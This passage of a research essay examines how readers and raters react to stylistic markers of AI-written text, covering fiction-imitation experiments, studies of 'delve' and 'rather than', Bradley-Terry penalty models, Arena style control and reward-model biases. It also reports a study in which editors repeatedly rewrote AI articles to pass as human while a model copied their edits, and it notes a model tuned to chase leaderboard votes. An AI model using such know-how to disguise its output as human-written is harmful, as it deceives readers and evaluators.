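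Clichés also complicate the idea that fine-tuning merely removed a signature. They are part of the signature because they are much more common in these models' prose than in the writers', but they are also faults in anyone's writing, and writers learn in workshops to cut them. A trained reader who marks down "a life raft in a sea of your own making" is showing feature dislike, which a rating of literary quality should include.

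### The missing guesses

The most useful evidence would be readers' guesses about who wrote each excerpt. Researchers could then compare trained readers who thought a prompted excerpt was AI-written with those who thought the same excerpt was human-written. A higher rejection rate among those who guessed AI would not prove a source penalty, since readers who dislike a text may guess "AI" for that reason. But if both groups rejected the excerpt equally often, a source penalty would be unlikely to explain the rejections. The published procedure describes asking readers for a choice and a written reason, but not for a guess about authorship.

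Some reports nevertheless describe the readers' preferences as if the readers had recognised which stories were AI-generated. Cooperman (2026), in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*, writes that the trained writers "smelled the difference instantly". The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) says more cautiously that experts could tell that people wrote better stories. The experiment shows which stories the experts judged better, but it cannot show whether they knew which ones people had written.

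The interviews cannot show whether writers marked text down because they thought it was AI. Chakrabarty and Dhillon spoke to 21 of the 28 writers a few weeks after the judging and gave each of them 15 pairs to discuss. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI text to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had chosen the AI text. Nobody discussed a pair in which the writer had rejected the AI text, which is where any such penalty would have occurred. Several writers were shocked that they had failed to recognise AI text, and one had "thought I had a better grasp of the ability to distinguish AI writing". Their remarks show that they believed they could spot AI, but not how often they had tried to or what they did when they thought they had succeeded.

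The researchers have released the written reasons, so others could count how many trained readers mentioned AI when they rejected an excerpt. A high count would be evidence of recognition, but a low count would be only weak evidence against it, because readers can suspect AI without writing it down.

### What trained and general readers value

The two groups may also have disagreed because they wanted different things from prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and described its emotional effect in broad terms such as "moving". Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and were more likely to discuss point of view, imagery and what a character understands. They also tended to pick out the same passages as one another. For example, two who judged an imitation of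 the French author Annie Ernaux both complained that one version explained too much.

Reactions to the Tulathimutte imitation show how the same feature can please trained readers and put off general readers. A trained reader liked the fine-tuned version for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", but a general reader had to reread it and preferred the human version for its simple language. Another general reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, known for very long sentences, were "so unbearably long". Prompted models usually write clear, orderly prose, so general readers could prefer it for its clarity and trained readers could find it predictable, even if neither group had any belief about who wrote it.

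Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to measure such differences using five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model that used the differences between two stories' features to predict which one the reader would prefer. Readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, variety of expression and the movement of emotion through the story.

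These profiles could explain why experts tend to prefer human stories and general readers often prefer AI ones, even if nobody recognised the AI ones. But they cannot rule recognition out. An expert who recognised AI stories by their flat emotional tone and rejected them for being AI-generated would have the same profile as one who dislikes flat stories. The groups also read mostly different stories, since critics judged two of the datasets while business students and MTurk workers judged two others. Some of the difference between the profiles may therefore come from the stories. Marco and colleagues also measured how much a feature helped to predict a reader's choices, which does not show whether the reader liked that feature.

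Whatever its cause, the difference between trained and general readers means that an evaluation's result depends on which group does the rating. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon would have found prompted AI slightly ahead on quality if they had hired only general readers, and far behind if they had hired only trained ones. Hiring more readers of one kind would have made either result more precise without bringing it closer to the other.

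### Short passages in borrowed styles

Critics of the experiment have mainly questioned the task. The Substack writer benmauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why attempts to prove that AI can write literature nearly always use "short, vibe-based excerpts" and models trained to imitate particular authors. Length also affects how easily readers recognise AI text. A habit of ending every scene by explaining it may go unnoticed in a 400-word passage but become obvious over a chapter. A fine-tuned model that reads like a human author in a short excerpt could have its own habits that readers would learn to recognise over a whole book.

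The imitation task also gave the fine-tuned model advantages over the writers. It had learned from an author's collected books, while each writer had 20 passages to study. The researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts, and they regenerated any excerpt that left out part of the summary. They describe no such correction for the human excerpts, and one that they reprint contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". They acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good at mimicking others, and that payment may not have brought out their best work. One writer described the task as labour done for money under time pressure. The 58% therefore shows only that trained readers slightly preferred the fine-tuned AI to these particular imitations, and they might not have preferred it to the writers' best work.

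Some of the imitated authors disliked the results. Cooperman quotes the novelist Sigrid Nunez as saying, "It isn't my style, my story, my sensibility, my philosophy of life". Yet readers chose the AI imitation of Nunez over the human imitations in 93% of style comparisons and 76% of quality comparisons. Seven in eight of those judgments came from general readers, and Nunez knows her own style better than any of the readers do. But unlike them, she also knew that a machine had written the passage.

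## Single words and constructions that readers have learned to notice

Fine-tuning changed nearly everything about GPT-4o's prose at once, so the trained readers' choices don't show which change made them prefer it. A *minimal pair* avoids this problem because its two texts differ in only one feature, such as an em dash in one and a comma in the other. If raters reliably choose the version with the comma, the dash must be the reason. The two answers about bread are almost a minimal pair, but one has both dashes and a "rather than", so raters could be reacting to either.

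Experiments with author labels also hold the text fixed, but they tell raters who supposedly wrote it. With a minimal pair, two versions that differ only in the marker, any difference in what raters believe about the two authors must come from the marker, as it might in a blind evaluation. A preference for one version still doesn't show why raters prefer it, since they may reject "delve" because it suggests ChatGPT or because it sounds pompous.

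Removing a phrase without changing the content is harder than removing a dash. Shortening "We report the median rather than the mean" to "We report the median" removes information as well as a stylistic marker. To address this, Zamaraeva and colleagues prepared three versions of each of 424 sentences from research papers: the original, one without the "rather than" clause, and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place, as in "We report the median across all five runs".

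Four open reward models then scored every version. All four gave the original a higher average score than the shortened sentence, but the version with the neutral clause showed 54% to 70% of the same gain. Comparing the original only with the shortened sentence would have made the effect of "rather than" on the scores look more than twice as large as it was. All four models came from one family, and no people rated the sentences.

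### "Delve" and "nuanced"

The studies closest to minimal pairs with human raters were designed to explain why models overuse certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts. They suspected that the people who rated responses during training had liked such words. To test this, they had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each abstract in a set, one with at least three of the words and one with none.

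Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and asked them to choose the better abstract in each of 20 pairs. Only five pairs compared a version containing the words with a version without them. Ten others were fillers in which neither abstract had any of the words, and the rest were practice items and checks. After excluding careless participants, they had 607 choices from the five test pairs and found no significant preference either way (p = 0.174).

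In half of the 30 pairs, however, the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence. In those pairs, participants chose the version *without* the words about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the fillers (p = 0.023) and about 48% for the other pairs. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 58% is a lead of about 0.33, well under half the plain answer's lead in the bread example. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI, since researchers and social media users had drawn attention to it that spring. ChatGPT had written both versions, so participants trying to avoid AI-generated text would still have chosen a ChatGPT abstract, though one that looked less like AI writing.

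The result is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15 percentage points. ChatGPT also wrote each version from scratch, so the two differed in more than the listed words. For example, telling it to use "surpasses" in an abstract would make the abstract worse if the word didn't fit the study's findings, regardless of what readers thought of the word itself.

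In their next experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated the collection of human feedback more closely. They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training that included human preferences, by having both continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. They then gave each word $w$ a score based on its frequency $f$ in the two sets of continuations:

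$$s(w) = \frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{f_{\text{after}}(w) - f_{\text{before}}(w)}{f_{\text{before}}(w)}$$

"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, which gives it a score of about 8.3. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

The trained Llama model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded any version that contained one of the 21 words from their earlier study, because they knew of the backlash against "delve". For each abstract they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and kept 30 pairs with large gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

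AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries where English is widely used, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from such countries, 90% of them in Africa. In 52.4% of the 4,039 choices left after exclusions, they preferred the version with more of the words that training had promoted. This preference is significant in a test that treats the choices as independent (p < 0.01). But the choices came from only 30 pairs of texts, and the preference was stronger in some pairs than in others. Juzek and Ward's regression, which accounts for this, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could be due to chance.

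"Nuanced", which Juzek and Ward had not removed, may have put raters off in the way that "delve" did. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, raters chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stuck out. Their scoring method could also explain the difference. A single "nuanced" adds more points than the average high-scoring version had in total, so an abstract could count as high-scoring almost entirely because of that word and contain few of the others that raters may have liked. The averages also imply that only about eight pairs contained it.

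Both studies fit the idea that an overused word is harmless or slightly attractive until people learn to associate it with AI. Neither study can confirm this, because the researchers came across both exceptions during the research and did not ask participants who they thought had written the abstracts. To show that its notoriety changed how people rate "delve", researchers would also need ratings of the same pairs from before the spring of 2024.

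### A phrase that annoyed two reviewers

Zamaraeva and colleagues asked about authorship. They began studying "rather than" after the phrase annoyed them in papers they were reviewing. They searched 4,744 language technology papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026 for it and for related constructions, and had GPT-6-sol check a sample of the matches. Use of "rather than" rose sevenfold between those years, while "instead of" became about a third less common and "as opposed to" declined even more, so the rise was not part of a general increase in phrases that draw a contrast.

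Two of the authors then read 1,000 uses of "rather than", one at a time in random order. They saw the sentence and the ones around it, but not the paper or its year. They were to mark any use that annoyed them, for whatever reason. One marked 11.5% of a random sample of uses from 2026, and the other marked 8.3%. For the 2019 papers, the figures were 1.6% and zero.

The annotators found "rather than" less annoying in the older papers, so a dislike of the words alone doesn't explain their judgments. Something about the newer uses or the annotators' expectations must also have mattered. Both annotators expected the 2026 uses to be more annoying, and they may have guessed the year even though it was hidden, because a sentence about chatbots is unlikely to date from 2019. That knowledge could have affected their judgments, as it can for assessors in an unblinded trial.

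Expectations can't easily explain which of the 2026 uses annoyed the annotators, though. GPT-6-sol rated how favourably each sentence presented the two alternatives, from −2 to +2, without seeing the annotators' labels. In the uses that annoyed the first annotator, the chosen alternative scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 points in the uses that did not. For the second annotator, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94. The annotators' instruction page gives an extreme example, a method that aims at accurate results "rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones", which may have taught them to look for contrasts with positions that nobody holds.

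Uses in which authors disclaimed something about their own work, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", were also unpopular. In a separate set of about 400 uses from real and model-written papers, the first annotator found 52% of these disclaimers annoying, compared with 9% of other uses. The second annotator's figures were 21% and 5%. Other known marks of AI writing in the surrounding sentences made no difference to either annotator's ratings.

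Disliking empty contrasts is feature dislike, but the feature is a way of arguing more than a phrase. A reader who objects to them has found a real fault, and a rating of writing quality should reflect it. Replacing "rather than" with "instead of" would not remove the fault, so a minimal pair that changes only the words could miss what readers dislike.

The two annotators rarely disliked the same sentences. The first marked 91 uses in the full set and the second marked 66, but they agreed on only 19, compared with about six expected by chance. Each was fairly consistent when judging repeated items, so the disagreement seems to come from different tastes, not just carelessness.

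Even a low rate of annoyance adds up over a long text. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The median 2026 paper had six uses, which would have about a 52% chance of annoying the first annotator. From the count in each paper, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first annotator and 42% contain one that would annoy the second. Raters who compare two short answers may therefore show little dislike of a phrase that would irritate them in a full report.

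Exposure may also increase the dislike, although the evidence is mixed. The first annotator felt that the phrase grew more annoying over time and began to notice patterns they had missed before. But the share of uses this annotator marked did not rise steadily. It was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% in successive fifths of the items. People's impressions of their own growing irritation may be a poor guide to how their ratings change.

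### Suspicion without annoyance

To find out whether "rather than" annoyed people because it sounded like AI, Zamaraeva and colleagues had the same two annotators guess who had written 142 three-sentence passages. Most came from parts of the papers that the annotators had not seen. Both knew the hypothesis by then, so they could have been looking for the phrase. Two other members of the team, who didn't know the hypothesis and had not taken part in the main annoyance labelling, judged 303 passages, including some from 2019 and some from papers that GPT models had written. The table shows how often each reader thought that a model had probably or definitely written the passage.

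| Reader | Source of the passages | With "rather than" | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 2026 papers | 73% | 34% |
| Second annotator | 2026 papers | 50% | 17% |
| Third reader, unaware of the hypothesis | 2026 papers | 48% | 20% |
| Fourth reader, unaware of the hypothesis | 2026 papers | 46% | 25% |
| Third reader | 2019 papers | 41% | 21% |
| Fourth reader | 2019 papers | 24% | 11% |
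| Third reader | GPT papers | 37% | 22% |
| Fourth reader | GPT papers | 43% | 22% |

Expectation alone cannot explain the pattern, because the readers who did not know the hypothesis also suspected passages containing "rather than" about twice as often, even in papers from 2019, which were almost certainly written without a language model. Neither could distinguish the GPT papers from the 2019 papers better than chance. If raters like these apply a source penalty, "rather than" could lower the ratings of human-written text as easily as those of AI-generated text.

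The passages with and without "rather than" also differed in other ways, which may have contributed to readers' suspicion. Writers tend to use the phrase when arguing for a choice, while passages without it may describe data or report a result. Removing the phrase from a passage and asking other readers to guess whether AI wrote it would show how much of the suspicion comes from the phrase itself.

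How strongly the annotators suspected AI was at most weakly related to how many of a paper's uses of "rather than" had annoyed them. Across 125 papers, the correlation was −0.01 for the first annotator and 0.18 for the second. The guesses of the two readers who did not know the hypothesis were also poor predictors of what had annoyed the annotators. If people found "rather than" annoying because they thought AI had written it, the passages that seemed most like AI should have come more consistently from the papers with the most annoying uses.

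Noisy measurements may hide part of the link. If two traits have a true correlation $\rho$, and the measurements have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ (the share of their variation that isn't noise), the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.21. Low reliabilities are plausible here because a paper's annoyance score often depended on only a few uses, and the annoyance labels and authorship guesses mostly concerned different passages. The true correlation behind the second annotator's 0.18 could therefore be substantial. Low reliability is a less convincing explanation for the first annotator's −0.01.

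The first annotator seems to dislike the features themselves, while the second may also be penalising the text for coming from AI. But neither annotator rated the quality of a paper, and a rater can lower a score without feeling annoyed. An annotator who infers from "rather than" that AI wrote an answer may reject it without irritation, either because of the source or because AI-generated answers seem more likely to contain mistakes. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that irritation is mainly a reaction to AI authorship, but suspicion could still affect ratings.

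### Markers that people start to avoid

Once a marker becomes well known, writers have a reason to remove it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) examined nearly 1.3 million preprint abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. It is so common that few readers would take it as a sign of AI, and the paper that flagged it received less attention.

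Geng and Trotta argue that the notorious words declined because authors were avoiding them. They reason that a drop caused by new models would have come later, since GPT-4o was released only in May. The timing supports their explanation for the start of the decline, but newer models that use "delve" less could have continued it, as Kosch and colleagues suspect.

The decline makes the word less informative. Suppose that half of all abstracts are AI-generated, and that "delve" appears in 5% of those and 0.2% of the human ones. An abstract containing "delve" has a 96% chance of being AI-generated. If models and their users cut the rate in AI-generated abstracts to 0.4%, the chance falls to 67%. A rater who learned the rule earlier will still feel 96% sure. Russell and colleagues' expert who relied on ChatGPT's favourite words had a similar problem in the batch with Claude's articles.

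Avoiding one marker can also create another. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) tested how long people could keep making a text look more human while a model copied their methods. GPT-5.2 wrote 21 news articles of about 200 words. Five native English speakers then edited each article in sequence, each revising the previous version so that a professor would believe a person had written it.

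Each editor also saw two example texts in the AI's current style. After every round, GPT-5.2 used the latest editor's changes and explanations to make similar changes to the next examples. A method that worked in one round could therefore look like AI writing in the next. A chain would have stopped early if two editors in a row had said their version was no more convincing than the one they received.

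No chain stopped early, and 100 of the 105 editors thought they had made the text more convincingly human. Three of the other five were in the last round, which may mean the task was getting harder. But no outside readers judged the results, and people who have just spent 20 minutes improving a text have an obvious reason to say they succeeded. They may also have thought the researchers wanted that answer.

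Nearly all of the fifth-round editors still found something to fix, even though four people had already rewritten the article to sound human. The editors had been led to believe that the text was AI-generated, and people who expect signs of AI may find them in almost any prose.

The edits made the vocabulary less varied. Mezeklieva measured the average number of words in a text before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below 72%. This figure ranged from about 115 to 290 in the original articles and fell by about 10 words with each round of editing. Sentence structure hardly changed. Errors became slightly more common in the early rounds, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Many editors said they had chosen simpler words or shorter sentences, and one explained a change by writing that "AI's don't make simple typos like this".

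GPT-5.2 could imitate these changes as soon as it saw them, so plain words and typos would soon stop being reliable signs of a human author if developers trained models on such text. Readers' beliefs may change more slowly. Mezeklieva points out that people still associate "delve" with AI, although newer models overuse it less. Similarly, a rater who sees typos as a sign of a human author may forgive a careless answer, or even prefer it to a correct one, long after models have learned to make the same mistakes.

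## What a style penalty does to training data and model rankings

Individual raters may forgive a typo or mark a text down for an em dash. When developers and leaderboard operators combine thousands of judgments, the style penalty can remain in the result, cancel out, or reverse a ranking, depending mainly on what the raters compare.

### A penalty term in the Bradley-Terry formula

The plain formula uses only the difference between two texts' scores. A style penalty adds a second difference. Let $m$ measure how strongly a text carries a stylistic signature, from 0 for none to 1 for a heavily marked text, and let $\delta$ be the log-odds that a rater takes off a text with an $m$ of 1. Then

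$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) - \delta(m_A - m_B)]}}$$

The score $r$ is now what a text would get from raters who don't react to the signature. The penalty can have any of the four causes, since $\delta$ describes only its size. A negative $\delta$ would mean that raters reward the signature. In the bread example, learning to recognise AI writing lowered the log-odds for the answer with dashes by about 1.05, so the cases below use that figure.

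When raters compare AI-generated text ($m = 1$) with human text ($m = 0$), the penalty shifts every comparison in the same direction. If the AI text would win 60% of the time among raters who ignore the signature, it wins only 34% among raters who apply a penalty of 1.05. Collecting ten times as many votes only narrows the margin of error around 34%. It is also impossible to tell from the votes that a penalty is responsible. If every AI text is fully marked and no human text is, a penalty of 1.05 has the same effect on the votes as prose that is worse by 1.05.

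When both texts come from models with equally strong signatures, $m_A - m_B$ is zero and the penalty cancels out, however large it is. If the signatures differ, the penalty can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A gives slightly better answers than model B and would win 57% of comparisons without the penalty, a lead of 0.30 in log-odds. If A's texts have an $m$ of 0.8 and B's an $m$ of 0.3, the penalty reduces A's lead by 1.05 × 0.5, or about 0.53. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and B moves ahead without having improved. On the Elo scale that leaderboards use, where odds of ten to one equal 400 points, B gains about 91 points on A.

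Developers also have one model write both responses to a prompt. If the two have the same content but only one has dashes, raters who apply the penalty choose the dashed version 26% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 1.05 lower. The developer then trains the language model towards higher scores, usually with a limit on how far it can move from its starting point. In the standard version of this method, ideal training changes the odds that the model writes the marked version as follows:

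$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{-\hat{\delta}/\beta}$$

Here $\hat{\delta}$ is the penalty that the reward model learned, and a larger $\beta$ means a tighter limit. If the model used dashes in 80% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.2, a learned penalty of 1.05 leaves dashes in about 2% of them and doesn't change the advice about bread.

Some markers of AI-generated text are harder to remove than a dash without losing information. If a reward model has learned to penalise "rather than", the penalty does not train the language model to keep the clause's information in another form.

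### A panel that learns to recognise the style

Few panels consist entirely of raters who recognise AI writing. If a share $p$ of the panel does, and the others ignore the signature, the panel's result is a weighted average:

$$P_{\text{panel}} = p\,P_{\text{recognise}} + (1 - p)\,P_{\text{ignore}}$$

The table shows what happens in the cases above when that share grows from 10% to 60%, either because the raters learn or because the developer hires different ones.

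| Comparison | Nobody recognises the style | 10% do | 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text's share against human text | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| Better model's share, equal signatures | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Better model's share, stronger signature | 57% | 56% | 50% |
| Dashed version's share against the same content without dashes | 50% | 48% | 36% |

In the first row, AI-generated text goes from winning to losing although the text is unchanged. A researcher who repeated a two-year-old comparison with such a panel could conclude that models had become worse writers. The change looks larger if the researcher reports majority verdicts from three raters, because the AI text's share then falls from 61% to 42%.

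The reward model is affected just as strongly. It learns a penalty of about 0.10 from the panel with 10% and about 0.59 from the panel with 60%. With the same limit on training as before, dashes would fall from 80% of answers to 71% under the smaller penalty and to 17% under the larger one.

### Votes between unnamed models

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects votes of this kind. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, explains that users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and learn the models' names only after voting. Since models write both answers, a style penalty can affect the ranking only where the models' signatures differ.

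LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation that then ran the site adjusted for some of those differences. It added style terms to the Bradley-Terry regression, with the opposite sign to the penalty above, so that a positive coefficient means voters favour a feature. Each term starts from the difference between the two answers divided by their sum:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

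By this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. After LMSYS put the terms on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

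The adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. All three models are now old. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and that length can accompany quality. For example, a worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, and the adjustment removes some of the credit for that improvement.

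Voters also prefer enthusiastic answers. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model classified the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found much the same among people who used a chat application for their own purposes and were occasionally asked to compare two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured answers that had richer formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users subconsciously took the wait as a sign of careful thought, which would be a case of cue inference that benefits the model.

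These results are the opposite of what a style penalty would produce. People associate long answers, lists and cheerfulness with chatbots, yet the average voter rewards them. However, *Cheems* (2025), which collected judgments for Chinese reward models, found that annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, although neither tendency was pronounced.

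An average coefficient can also hide a minority of voters who dislike length. A coefficient of about 0.25 could mean that every voter likes length a little, or that 90% favour it by 0.35 and 10% penalise it by 0.65. None of these regressions includes em dashes, "delve" or "not X but Y", so voters could be penalising those while rewarding length. An operator could easily add such terms, since the method accepts any feature that software can count. The new coefficients would still be observational and would still average over voters who recognise the marker and voters who don't.

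Even a small penalty could change which model tops a leaderboard. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat topped Scale AI's ranking, 19 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. If Scale AI's points follow the usual Elo scale and $\delta$ is 1.05, a difference of about 0.1 in $m$ would be enough to produce or erase that lead.

### Voters who can tell which model they are reading

Arena hides the models' names during a vote, but voters can still see their styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that someone who sets out to identify the model behind an unnamed Arena answer can succeed more than 95% of the time. Most voters presumably make no such effort. In an informal test described on Ecosyste.ms, one person practised on 20 questions and then matched 13 of 20 answers to the right model, when guessing would have given about three. One enthusiast's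 result is weak evidence about the average voter, but it suggests that people can learn the skill with practice.

Arena and Scale AI both provide that practice by revealing the models' names after each vote, much like the feedback that helped Milička and colleagues' Czech readers. But most people don't stay long enough to benefit much. About 60% of Scale AI's users made three comparisons or fewer, while the Czech readers judged 17 pairs.

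Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives the best sign that familiarity affects votes. Since March 2026, the site has converted 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, and it added a term to the regression to remove the advantage. Users may have recognised a familiar style and liked it, in which case recognition raised the ratings. They may also have picked that company's model because its answers suit them, or the new answer may have fitted better with the earlier conversation.

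Arena's other changes show how hard it is to find one correction that works everywhere. In August 2025 it noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for that leaderboard while it investigated. A value of $\delta$ estimated from casual chat may therefore be wrong for research questions, and probably also for letters or fiction.

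### Reward models and the markers that developers remove

A reward model can turn a slight preference among its raters into a strong one, and it can acquire preferences that they never had. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on responses that differed in features such as length, jargon and vagueness. The mismatch was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models favoured much more than people did, but only about 15% for structure, such as lists.

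People vote for plainer answers often enough that these votes can be used to test reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) searches 140,000 Arena votes for cases in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A reward model that has learned only that long answers tend to win will get those cases wrong.

Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how closely reward scores followed a text's resemblance to a given model's writing. This resemblance explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some models (correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4). These models came from families that appear often in public preference data. The paper suggests that reward models trained on such data may reward a recognisable style instead of quality. In the penalised formula, $\delta$ would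 then be negative for familiar styles.

Developers have reasons to adapt to whatever voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to Arena's data let some companies fit their models to the site. In April 2025, Arena said that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same model fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

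Yet the changes that developers announced in 2025 and 2026 mostly remove features that voters had rewarded. *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI listed "fewer emojis" among its improvements to that model in March 2025. The updated model reached second place on Arena, so using fewer emojis can't have hurt it badly, though it had improved in other ways too. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow instructions not to use em dashes, which he called a "small-but-happy win" (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*). This change helped only users who gave that instruction.

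Later updates changed ChatGPT's responses for all users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe three updates to its everyday models in the first half of 2026. The 3 March update reduced caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", the 16 March update reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and the 28 May update reduced overly long answers and excessive bullet points. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released that May, also produced less unnecessary formatting and fewer follow-up questions.

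Anthropic also uses written instructions. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the prompt the model receives before every conversation in the company's own apps. The prompt tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", to use only the formatting needed for clarity, and to remember that clichés typically add no meaning. The Daily AI Digest's *How To Combat Claude-Slop* (2026) says that Anthropic's guide to the same model has a section on stopping it from writing like an AI. The newsletter adds that people first praised Claude's voice, then began to ridicule it as its habits became familiar.

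None of these statements shows that paid annotators had marked the features down. OpenAI says its update of 3 March reflected user feedback, which could mean complaints from people who had read the same phrases for months. Such complaints are compatible with the Arena results, because an Arena voter sees a bulleted list once and finds it useful, while someone who uses ChatGPT all day sees hundreds. Zamaraeva and colleagues' estimates show how such irritation adds up over a whole paper. Developers who relied on single comparisons would learn what voters prefer, but would find out about frequent users' irritation from customers.

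### Whether a choice is a preference at all

A style coefficient measures how much a feature changes votes, without showing whether the votes deserve to count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have to settle this before they decide how to combine ratings. Reward models assume that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and later psychologists showed that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for one. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types:

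| Type of response | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task, or a rater who misread it | Fix the task or screen the raters |
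| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though it may not be firmly settled | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as an unsettled but genuine preference. These proportions apply only to ratings already found to be inconsistent, not to ratings in general.

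The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in these ratings was systematic. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the less consistent ones. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift that filtering produces, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two groups. If the groups were of equal size and rated comparable prompts, removing one would move the overall average by only about half as much. Part of the gap may also arise because an annotator who places nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce better reward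 models. Their figures do show that the choice of annotators can change many labels, and a panel with more raters who recognise AI would have that effect.

Choices between two competent answers are probably the least stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 74% of the time when they had first found it much better, and 59% of the time when they had found it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Still, a dash could most easily decide a choice when the preference is slight. In Ghafouri and colleagues' terms, such a preference would often be constructed, and the dash would be the feature that stood out.

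### Measurement invariance

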